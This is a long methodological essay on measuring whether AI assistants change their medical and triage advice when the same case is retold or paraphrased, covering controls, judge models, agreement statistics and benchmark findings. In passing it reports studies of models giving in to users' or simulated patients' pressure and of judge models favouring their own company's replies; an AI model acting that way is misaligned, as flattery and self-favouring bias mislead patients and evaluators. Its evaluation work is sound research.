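It is hard to tell whether a particular phrase misled a model. In one case from *Same Illness, Different Voice*, the original said that a man with dementia had no hallucinations, and the retelling in a cultural voice had him say that he saw no "phantoms or spirits". Eight of 11 models then chose Lewy body dementia, which often involves hallucinations, and the researchers concluded that the models had read the metaphor as a symptom. But eight models also chose it when another retelling said plainly "I ain't seeing things" and included the original text, so the phrase "phantoms or spirits" is probably not the main explanation.

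Retellings often make ages and dates implicit. "I turned 50 the year my daughter married" reveals the speaker's age only if the assistant knows the year of the wedding, and "since Tuesday" means two days only if it knows that today is Thursday. The auditor in the 1,000-case study accepted a fact in any form. Only about half of the retellings in patients' voices gave the age as a number, compared with nearly all of those in the clinical voice, so a test of voice can partly become a test of whether the assistant can work out the patient's age.

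### How well can models and people judge sameness?

Automated checks used to rely on similarity scores, which measure how close two texts are in a model's internal representation. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) warn that these scores can miss negation, timing and severity. For example, "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as very similar.

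They used entailment models instead, which estimate whether one text logically follows from another. A paraphrase passed if at least two of three models found that it and the original each followed from the other. Of 2,000 machine-written variants of medical questions, 1,776 passed. Two language models acting as judges rejected 23 of these. A clinician who had not seen their verdicts rejected 15, all among the 23. The final set of 1,761 probably contains few variants that change the original question's meaning, although it depends on one clinician's judgement.

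Two-way entailment does not work for full tellings, because the filter would reject every message with a story in it. The nurse's summary follows from the worried message, apart from the man's sex, but the missed shifts in that message do not follow from the summary. For full tellings, a tester can require only that the telling entail the fact sheet, and check the additions separately.

For short questions, people mostly agree with careful filters about whether two versions ask the same thing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combined an entailment filter with a model judge, then asked people to check about 1,250 pairs. In 92 to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the annotators agreed that the two questions asked exactly the same thing.

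The more consistent a model is, the larger the share of its apparent failures that a few bad paraphrases could cause. On school maths problems, Faghih and colleagues counted how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across the paraphrases. When they added GPT-5 as a second judge of the paraphrases, the rate for Llama 3 8B barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and for GPT-4.1 mini from 2.7% to 1.4%. They reasonably conclude that instability survives stricter filtering, but between a third and a half of it disappeared for these two stronger models. The rates are based on a few dozen questions at most, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

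The model that writes the paraphrases should not also judge them. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models fail. DeepSeek-V3, the judge during training, accepted 87.5% of the finished paraphrases. Two other models accepted 84 to 86%, and human annotators accepted 83% of a smaller sample. The small model may have learned to write paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 in particular would accept, though the differences are small. The similar rates also do not show that people and models accepted the same paraphrases.

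### Four ways to get tellings

| Method | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal edits | One difference at a time, so the cause of a change is clear | Cannot reproduce a whole way of telling a story |
| Machine-written retellings | Thousands of cases at low cost | Added details and overly tidy language |
| Expert-written retellings | Close control of facts and emphasis | Slow to write, and limited by the expert's idea of how patients talk |
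| Accounts from real people | Real vocabulary, order and omissions | No shared fact sheet and no matching second telling |

Minimal edits are the least likely to change the problem. Romanou and colleagues had a model judge 2,400 questions with typos, missing minor words, or words split or run together, and it found only five that had lost something essential. Those five involved phrases such as "greater than", or small words like "of" that relate two quantities.

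Models can reword problems at a much larger scale than people can. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model refused to paraphrase only 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit content. That number is negligible for a general benchmark, but in a test about abuse or sexual health, refusals could remove many of the most important cases.

Models that write paraphrases can also stay too close to the original or stray too far from it. When Yu and colleagues compared several, Qwen3-8B kept the meaning 98.7% of the time but tended to produce near copies. Qwen2.5-3B varied its wording much more but kept the meaning only 64.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both measures, though it judged its own paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues warn that machine paraphrases may be easier for models because they standardise the language. A low flip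 rate on these paraphrases may not carry over to messages from the public.

Real accounts avoid that problem but are hard to compare. *HealthTale* (2026), which describes a tool that helps patients set out their medical histories, reports from interviews with patients and clinicians that patients had trouble remembering their histories, putting events in order and giving a complete account. A fixed fact sheet removes these difficulties. One compromise is to give members of the public the facts of an invented case, ask them to write the message in their own words, and then check it like any other telling.

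### Three controls

Careful checking still leaves several explanations for a change in advice. Three extra versions of each case help to separate them.

The first is a neutral paraphrase that matches the marked voice in length and in how the model generated it. *Same Illness, Different Voice* used a temperature of 0.25 for the clinical retellings and 0.90 for the patients' voices. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The patients' versions were also more than twice as long, and in the first person. Any of these differences could affect the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not make a matched neutral version.

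Suppose an assistant gives the right advice in 90 of 100 original cases, 84 longer neutral paraphrases and 80 messages in a worried voice. The drop from 90 to 84 comes from retelling the cases at greater length, and only the further drop to 80 comes from the worried voice. Without the neutral version, the whole drop would seem to come from the worry. The padding in the neutral version must carry no evidence, or that version will describe a different problem.

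The second control includes the whole original text along with the story. If the advice still changes, a missing fact cannot be the reason. The 1,000-case study included a version of this control by accident, because the model that wrote the retellings sometimes pasted the original text at the end. The models still did worse on those retellings than on the clinical ones. This control cannot separate the effect of the voice from the effects of added details or length, and a message that tells the same story twice is odd.

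The third is the changed-fact version, which shows whether a steady answer comes from understanding the case or from ignoring its details. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested this with 50 programming problems and six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. When they deleted words step by step, about 85% of the models' programs still passed the original tests. When they swapped a crucial word, such as "max" for "min", 46% still passed the original tests, so in those cases the models had apparently solved the old problem.

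The other 54% may not all be successful adaptations, because a program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem. An advice test should therefore check that the answer moves to the correct rung.

Familiar cues seem to make the old answer more likely. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one, the share of programs that still passed after a word swap fell from 46% to 34%. The words "heart attack" in the father's history might similarly prompt emergency advice even after the tester removes this morning's episode. They belong on the fact sheet, so they should stay in both versions, but a second case without a family history would help show whether they affect the advice.

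Editing the finished telling is the best way to make the changed-fact version, because a fresh retelling would bring in other differences. An edit that removes the episode at rest must also remove its ten minutes and the sweating, because "and I was sweating" would otherwise seem to refer to the stairs. Since this changes several details at once, the tester needs further versions, such as one that keeps the episode at rest and removes only the sweating, to find out which detail the assistant responds to.

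## How is a change in advice scored and told apart from chance?

A tester who sends the man's three chest-pain messages to an assistant ten times each gets 30 free-text replies. The tester has to record what each reply advises, then compare the differences between tellings with the differences among replies to the same telling.

### Turning replies into comparable advice

The simplest method is to place each reply on an ordered scale, such as four levels from emergency care to care at home. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) did this for 60 triage cases answered by three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. Two larger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as judge models, reading each reply and assigning it a level.

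Some conditional replies do not settle on a single step. One recommended the emergency department if the patient's blood pressure was above 180/120, a same-day clinic if it was between 140 and 180, and otherwise a review within two weeks. When the researchers added a "deferred" label, both judges gave it to four of Gemma 12B's 60 replies, and a clinician considered three of the four appropriate. All four had counted as correct on the four-step ladder, so the accuracy score did not show that the model had left the decision open.

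In a consistency test, coders could score the same conditional reply as the top step once and the second step the next time. It helps to give them the fact sheet and ask what the reply tells this particular patient to do. If that depends on something the patient doesn't know, the reply needs its own label.

Scoring also has to account for unfinished replies. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of models that give in when users challenge them, 10 of the 48 replies that people labelled had been cut off by a length limit. The annotators' agreement on those ten was barely better than chance. If worried messages draw longer replies, more of those replies will be cut off.

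Software that extracts the answer can distort results even more. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that picked out a model's final answer, and the model's score on school maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Rigid answer matching can also make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is.

A ladder records only urgency, and advice about a family quarrel may not fit one. Splitting replies into separate recommendations keeps more of the content. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a model breaks texts into individual statements, and an algorithm groups those that mean the same thing. An advice test would keep only the statements that are recommendations.

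The coder must also decide whether a reply recommends an action or merely mentions it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) has a judge decide whether a reasonable clinician would read the action as part of the reply's own plan. A conditional recommendation, such as "Do this if the patient is stable", can count if the reply clearly adopts the action.

Counting shared recommendations can mislead in the same way as measuring text similarity. If two replies give the man the same four instructions, but one adds a call to 999 and the other a call to his GP tomorrow, they share four of six recommendations but differ on how urgently he should seek help, which matters most.

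A judge model can instead compare two replies and judge whether a person following them would act differently. This comes closest to what the tester wants to know, but the result depends on the judge's instructions. The judge in *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) extracts the main medical action from each answer, ignores doses unless they change the type of action, and defaults to "mismatch" in unclear cases. In a consistency test, that default would raise the flip rate, and ignoring doses could hide a dangerous change.

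Judges seem better at noticing a difference than at deciding how much it matters. *When Documents Disagree* (2026) compares guidance from transplant centres using labels such as "consistent", "divergent" and "contradictory", and has the judge rate the clinical significance of any conflict. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026), two people checked 200 similar comparisons. On the 146 where they agreed, the judge's kappa with them was 0.84, though this excludes the hardest pairs. On clinical significance, kappa was only 0.39.

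Comparing pairs also takes much more work, since 30 replies to one case make 435 pairs but need only 30 codings if each reply is coded separately. Separate coding also shows whether the advice became more or less urgent. It is therefore the better default where a ladder fits, with paired comparisons as a check.

### Why the size of the change matters

A plain flip rate treats all changes alike. If the man's advice moves from "emergency care now" to "a doctor within two days", someone will at least see him. If it moves to "care at home", perhaps nobody will. A tester can give larger jumps more weight:

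| Change in advice | Flip rate | Steps moved | Steps squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency to a doctor within two days | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency to a routine appointment | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Emergency to care at home | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose two assistants each change their advice in 12 of 100 cases, one always by a single step and the other always by three. Both have a flip rate of 12%, but the average movement across all 100 cases is 0.12 steps for the first and 0.36 for the second.

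Most changes in advice may be small. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared free-text answers with a forced-choice format, in which the model could reply only with one of four letters. In 29 of the 35 cases that a model got right in one format and wrong in the other, the wrong answer was off by one step.

These weights are appropriate only if the steps are equally far apart, which is doubtful. For a possible heart attack, the step down from emergency care is far more dangerous than the step from a routine appointment to care at home. Clinicians can set the weights before the test, and the tester can report separately how often the advice moved into or out of the emergency category.

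### Checking a judge model against people

To validate a judge, at least two people independently label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which telling produced each reply. The sample should include extra examples of rare outcomes, since a random sample might contain almost no dangerous changes. Their agreement with each other shows how clear the categories are.

Finer categories are harder for both human annotators and model judges to apply. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B classified how models responded when a user disagreed with them. On items where two human annotators agreed, it matched them 44.9% of the time with four outcome categories and 85.2% with two. The annotators' agreement with each other on the four categories was also low, with a kappa of only 0.54. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three judges agreed almost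 perfectly with two clinicians (kappas of 0.94 and 0.96) on whether a model had given in to a simulated patient's pressure, but the panel tended to miss replies that avoided the issue.

High raw agreement can overstate how well a judge matches people's preferences. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. On one set of paired answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's preferences 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51. Some of that gap may come from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

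Another forgiving measure counts a judge as right if it comes within one level of the human score. By that measure, the judges in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) agreed with clinicians on triage quality 84% of the time, while clinicians agreed with each other 63% of the time. On an action ladder, the same measure would count a judge as right even if it confused emergency care with an appointment in two days.

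The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and used four models to judge whether the replies dealt properly with the gap. The models, all current in mid-2026, were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They approved 66 to 84% of a sample of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician approved only 74% of the replies that all four models approved, so adding more model judges did not remove the need for human ratings.

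A model should not be the only judge of its own replies. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them as overconfident on average. Part of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab still found a smaller tendency for judges to favour their own company's model, but the cause is uncertain because there was only one model per company.

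*Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that a constant bias largely cancels out when a study compares two conditions. In an advice test, the bias cancels only if the judge is equally lenient towards replies to every telling. A judge might well read the same instruction as more urgent when it comes with several sentences of sympathy. The tester should therefore hide the telling from the judge and check how well the judge agrees with people on each telling separately.

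Judges can be inconsistent or biased. The two in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reversed about 14% of their preferences between paired answers when the comparisons were repeated, mostly on a minority of questions. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position, so anyone comparing pairs should run them in both orders.

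Finally, a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one case from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a clinician and a judge both marked down a reply to a pregnant user as incomplete. The clinician objected to the missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge objected to other omissions. Asking the judge to quote the sentence that contains the advice makes such mismatches easier to spot.

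### How much disagreement is chance?

Suppose the assistant advises emergency care in 90% of its replies to the nurse's summary and 60% of its replies to the message that plays the symptoms down. The rest of the time it advises seeing a doctor within two days. Let p be the probability of each action under the first telling and q the probability under the second. The chance that two replies disagree is:

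- across the two tellings: 1 − Σpq
- between two runs of the first telling: 1 − Σp²
- between two runs of the second telling: 1 − Σq²

Σ means the sum over all actions. In the example, replies to the two tellings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so they disagree 42% of the time. Two runs of the summary disagree 18% of the time and two runs of the other message 48%, which averages 33%. The difference between 42% and 33%, 9 percentage points, is the excess disagreement due to the telling.

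Subtracting the average noise floor from the disagreement across tellings always leaves a simple expression:

excess = (1 − Σpq) − ½[(1 − Σp²) + (1 − Σq²)] = ½Σ(p − q)²

The excess is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. In the example it is half of 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.09, while the probability of emergency advice has fallen by 30 percentage points. Because the formula squares the differences, a 10-point shift between two possible actions produces an excess of only 1%. A report should give both the excess and the change in probability, since a reader who sees only "9% excess disagreement" is unlikely to guess that the shift was 30 points.

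The tester needs to repeat both tellings, because the noise floor can differ between them. If the tester measured it only on the nurse's summary, the excess would seem to be 42 − 18 = 24%. If they measured it only on the message that plays the symptoms down, the excess would seem to be 42 − 48 = −6%, and a large effect would disappear.

The tester cannot calculate a noise floor from one run per telling, a point that *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes about benchmarks in general. Even with repeats, putting observed frequencies straight into the squared formula exaggerates the excess. If the true probability of emergency advice is 90% under both tellings, the true excess is zero, but five runs of each will produce an average excess of 3.6% by chance. Counting disagreements between separate runs and then subtracting the noise floor avoids this bias, although the result for a single case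 can be negative.

Repeats are still needed at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that tiny rounding differences can change a reply depending on the hardware and on which other requests the computer processes at the same time.

Published noise figures also use different definitions. *ALLMTS* (2026) tests medical triage systems ten times on each of 50 scenarios and counts a scenario as flipped if any of the ten answers differs. For the least steady system, 13 scenarios (26%) flipped. This kind of figure is not comparable with one based on pairs of runs. An assistant that gives its usual answer 95% of the time will disagree with itself in 9.5% of pairs, but it has a 40% chance of at least one change in ten runs.

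Random coding errors also shrink the measured excess. If a judge assigns the wrong one of two actions 5% of the time, the 9% excess in the example falls to 7.3%, because the errors make the two tellings look more alike. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how rewording the instructions affects judges, similarly reports that a judge which often disagrees with itself seems less sensitive to wording than it is.

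A change in advice can exceed repeat-sampling noise and still have little to do with the feature under study. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam-style cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them, compared with 14.1% after a paraphrase of one sentence. They also re-examined a set of 100 triage cases using two Llama 3.1 models. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced changes beyond repeat-sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when Yang and colleagues compared them with the effects of paraphrasing.

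The neutral paraphrase used for comparison has to change about as much text as the retelling being tested. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of wording changed from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. Their comparison makes effects hard to detect, because some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, and a sample of 100 cases could easily miss small effects. The Llama models they tested are also old. Still, the results show why repeating the identical prompt cannot replace a matched neutral paraphrase.

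### Which way does the advice move?

Suppose a test covers 200 cases, each with one reply to a neutral summary and one to a message that downplays the symptoms. The advice becomes less urgent in 30 cases, more urgent in 10 and stays the same in 160. The flip rate is 40/200, or 20%. The net shift is the number of changes in one direction minus the number in the other, as a share of all cases. Here it is 20/200, or 10 percentage points towards less urgent care.

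McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether such an imbalance could easily be luck. It uses only the cases that changed:

McNemar statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

Here b and c are the numbers of cases that changed in each direction. If both directions were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large would occur about twice in 1,000 tests. When few cases change, an exact version of the test is safer. It treats each changed case as a coin toss and calculates how often 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10.

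If 20 cases had moved each way, the flip rate would still be 20%, but the net shift and the McNemar statistic would both be zero. This could be due to noise alone, which tends to change advice equally in both directions, or to the telling making advice more urgent for some problems and less urgent for others. The excess disagreement distinguishes the two, because shifts in opposite directions do not cancel when squared.

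*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found a similar contrast in real emergency records. Five models assigned urgency levels to 9,346 pairs of records that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super gave different levels in 43.8% of pairs, but the woman received the less urgent level in 92 pairs for every 100 in which the man did. Gemini-3-Flash gave different levels in only 11.7% of pairs, but its ratio was 134 to 100.

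These figures give net shifts of about 1.8 points against men for Nemotron and 1.7 points against women for Gemini. The models therefore differ greatly in how often gender changes the answer, even though their net shifts are nearly the same size. A ratio alone doesn't show this difference because it leaves out how many pairs changed.

### What kappa and entropy add

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can also compare the advice given to two tellings. Suppose an assistant gives emergency advice in 90 of 100 cases under each telling. Both tellings get emergency advice in 84 cases and less urgent advice in four, so the advice matches 88% of the time. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

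Kappa is low here partly because the answers vary so little. When nearly every case gets the same advice, a few changes can lower kappa sharply. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.85 for the same data. Both numbers are correct, but a reader needs the underlying counts to interpret them. For an action ladder, weighted kappa penalises large jumps more than small ones, usually in proportion to the square of the number of steps.

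Normalised entropy measures how widely an assistant's answers to one telling are spread:

normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log K

K is the number of possible actions. The result is 0 if every run gives the same advice and 1 if all the actions are equally common. On the four-step ladder, the nurse's summary scores 0.23 and the message that plays down the symptoms scores 0.49, so the advice varies more between runs for the message.

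Entropy cannot show whether two tellings get the same advice. An assistant that always sends the nurse's patient to hospital and always tells the worried man to stay at home scores 0 on both. Entropy also ignores the order of the steps, so an even split between emergency care and care at home gets the same score as an even split between two neighbouring steps. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, the 12 models had near-zero entropy on repeated clinical decisions, but individual models agreed with individual physicians in 28 to 76% of cases, depending on the pair.

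### How certain are the results?

A test with 100 cases, two tellings of each case and ten runs of each telling produces 2,000 replies but still covers only 100 problems. Suppose the assistant always changes its advice on 20 of them and never on the rest. Treating the ten pairs of replies per case as 1,000 independent results gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points around the 20% flip rate. The correct margin is about 8 points, because repeating the same cases adds no information about other cases.

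The tester can handle this with a bootstrap by case. They draw 100 cases at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the replies to each case together, then recalculate the flip rate and the net shift. They repeat this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results for each measure is its 95% confidence interval. Afrasyab similarly resampled prompts instead of replies when analyzing the 50 replies coded by clinicians, because they came from only 33 different prompts.

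Some tests use a "worst telling" score, which counts a case as passed only if the assistant gives the right advice for every telling. This score falls as the tester adds tellings, even if the telling has no effect on the assistant's accuracy. For example, an assistant that is right 90% of the time and errs at random will pass 73% of cases with three tellings each, but only 35% with ten.

The same bias affects a test that reports only the telling with the lowest overall accuracy. If 100 cases are each told in ten ways, and true accuracy is 90% for every telling, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be around 85%. For a fair comparison, a tester can submit one telling ten times and take its lowest score, or use half the cases to find the worst telling and the other half to measure its accuracy.

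### Showing that advice is stable

A non-significant difference does not show that the advice is stable, since a small test can miss a large effect. When Afrasyab reordered the answer options in 100 exam questions, GPT-5.5 correctly answered four questions it had previously got wrong and still answered correctly all those it had previously got right. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.125, which is not significant. But the data were also compatible with a change of more than five points, so Afrasyab could not call the two versions equivalent.

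Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes there is a meaningful shift unless the data show otherwise. The tester first sets a margin, the largest net shift that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a shift beyond the margin in either direction. The result passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

In the example where 20 of 200 cases move each way, the net shift is zero, but the 90% interval runs from about −5.2 to +5.2 points. The assistant would pass with a margin of 10 points and narrowly fail with a margin of 5. The number of cases needed depends on both the flip rate and the margin.

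The choice of margin therefore needs a reason. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters usually disagree by more than that. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the narrowest margin its data can support, which would be 5.2 points in the example. Readers can then decide whether that margin is narrow enough, which it may not be for emergency advice.

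A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) gave models the same puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's test detected a difference for four models, but every gap was under 5 points, within the declared 10-point margin.

An assistant can convincingly pass a test of net shift and still change its advice to individual users, as it did in a fifth of cases in the 20-and-20 example. Singh found the same problem in 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. The share of individual questions on which the result changed was typically about five times the change in overall accuracy. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A claim of stable advice therefore also needs an upper limit on excess disagreement.

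### Splitting the variation between its sources

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing in the 1970s, estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each part of the test. For advice scored on a ladder, the main parts would be:

| Source of variation | Meaning in an advice test |
|---|---|
| Case | Some problems are more urgent than others, as they should be |
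| Telling | One telling gets more urgent advice across all cases |
| Case × telling | A telling raises the urgency of some cases and lowers that of others |
| Format | Forced-choice answers are more or less urgent overall than free text |
| Telling × format | The telling has a larger effect in one format |
| Run | The identical input gets different answers |

Answer format belongs in the table because it can raise or lower scores considerably. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 4B gave acceptable advice on 55.0% of conversational cases when it had to choose a letter and 71.7% when it answered in free text. The larger Gemma 3 12B fell from 81.7% with letters to 71.7% in free text.

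Once the tester has estimated these variances, they can calculate how dependable a score would be under different designs. With the format fixed, the dependability of a case's average score is:

case variance / (case variance + (telling + case × telling) / number of tellings + run / total number of replies)

In an invented example, the variances are 1.00 for case, 0.04 for telling, 0.10 for case × telling and 0.06 for run. One reply to one telling has a dependability of 0.83. Four more runs of that telling raise it only to 0.87, because repeating a telling cannot average out its effect. Using five tellings with one run each raises it to 0.96.

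Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three models, each using four versions of the instructions. Repeated ratings with the same model and instructions agreed very well, with a typical reliability of 0.93. Once other models and instructions also counted as possible sources of error, the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74. Five repeats raised it to only 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two sets of instructions reached 0.88.

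Averaging over tellings helps a tester estimate the urgency an assistant assigns to a case. But the man with chest tightness sends one message and acts on one reply, so the figure for a single telling and a single run is closer to his experience.

The method treats the steps of the ladder as equally spaced, and its estimates are rough when a source of variation has few levels. With only three models, Kishore's estimate of how much they differed in overall severity was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A tester with three deliberately chosen tellings should therefore draw conclusions only about those three. Dependability can also be high when the ratings share a bias. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated model ratings, and none of the reliability or agreement measures detected it. Kishore found it only by comparing the gap between model and human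 scores with the length of each text.

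## What have paraphrase benchmarks shown?

Researchers were testing language models on reworded questions before ChatGPT existed, mostly questions about general knowledge, school science and mathematics. Their benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) rarely involve advice, but they show fairly clearly that rewording the questions can change many of a model's individual answers while barely changing its average score.

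The early results come from older models that few people would now use for advice. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, which states the same facts in different fill-in-the-blank sentences, and found that the models of the time often completed them inconsistently. Melanie Sclar and colleagues then created FormatSpread, which changes only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and separators. According to Sadrieh's 2026 thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, they found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions with 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the wording could change how the models ranked.

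### How much of the sensitivity came from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the marking was often at fault. They tested seven small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, such as Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 mini. Each model answered questions from six benchmarks using 12 templates, which supply the text around a question. One template begins "Review the available options and select the one you think is correct", and another numbers the options instead of lettering them.

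One study compared two ways of marking answers to multiple-choice questions. The traditional method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options. The alternative lets the model write its answer and asks a judge model whether it matches the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge model, the standard deviation was half a point.

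Rankings became steadier too. This table gives the average correlation between the rankings that different templates produced, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Benchmark | Traditional scoring, four open models | Judge model, same four | Judge model, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the fair comparison because traditional scoring covered only the four open models. Their rankings still varied considerably on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Adding the three commercial models probably raised the correlation because they were better than the open ones, and rewording is less likely to reverse the order of models that are far apart in performance.

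Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence is good for average scores. Llama 2 7B, an older model, showed the same pattern, with its standard deviation falling from 14 points to 2, so the pattern is not limited to newer models. On MATH, where the traditional scoring software already recognised equivalent ways of writing an answer, the judge made almost no difference. The judge also agreed closely with human markers, although the wording of a judge's own instructions can matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested reworded instructions and found that one judge kept the same preference on only eight of ten questions, and another on only seven.

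The human marking also shows how much results on individual questions varied between templates. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues present the results as further evidence of stability, but the models were right under every template or wrong under every template on only 73% of questions overall. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%, meaning that Gemma 2 was right with some templates and wrong with others on nearly half of them.

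Twelve templates give a model many chances to slip, so those figures overstate how often any two templates disagree. The kappa values in the same table allow a rough conversion:

disagreement between two templates = (1 − kappa) × disagreement expected by chance

Kappa was 0.81 overall and 0.67 on GPQA Diamond. Because chance disagreement cannot exceed 50% when each answer is marked right or wrong, two templates chosen at random gave different results on at most about 9% of questions overall and 16% on GPQA Diamond. That is a much smaller problem than FormatSpread suggested, but it is too large to call an artefact of scoring, since people marked these answers. The figures also exclude changes from one wrong answer to another.

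### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves instead of the instructions around them. Their 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, wrote free-form answers at settings meant to remove random variation. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points. The table compares that change with what happened to individual questions in SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions:

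| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Original result differs from the most common one | At least two different results across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | −1.2 | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | −0.3 | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |

Average accuracy hides changes in a model's answers between wordings, partly because gains and losses cancel out. Some changes don't affect accuracy at all. The researchers marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a model that guesses wrongly on one wording and declines to answer another scores zero both times. In an advice test, the equivalent might be telling one person to stay at home and another to ask a doctor, when both should have gone to hospital.

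Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, asked four pathology models multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions caused no statistically significant change in any model's accuracy, but it changed between 8 and 23% of answers. Adding a new framing sentence or a persona to the paraphrase raised the figure to 25%.

SlideChat gave the most consistent answers of the four systems when questions were reworded, but it hardly used the slides. In a separate test of 1,227 questions, it answered 74.8% correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. Its consistency may therefore come partly from patterns learned in training, such as which answers tend to be correct. Removing the slide served as a changed-fact control. The rewording test alone would have made SlideChat look like the most dependable system.

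Developers can also improve consistency without improving accuracy. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a chest X-ray model extra training to make it less sensitive to wording. Its flip rate on 158 yes-or-no questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

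### Why the changes cancel out

Average scores can understate the effect of rewording, because a new wording more often helps with some questions and hurts with others than makes every question harder. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings. It gets 68 right in both, 12 right only in the first and 10 right only in the second. Its scores are 80 and 78, a difference of two points, but the result changes on 22 questions.

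Sadrieh measures how much of the variation on individual questions a fixed ranking of wordings cannot explain:

interaction share = 1 − (gap between the best and worst wordings' average scores / average gap between the best and worst wordings on each question)

In the example, this is 1 − 2/22, or 91%. It averaged 54% across four models from two families. A tester therefore cannot fix the problem by recommending one good wording to everyone, because the best wording depends on the question.

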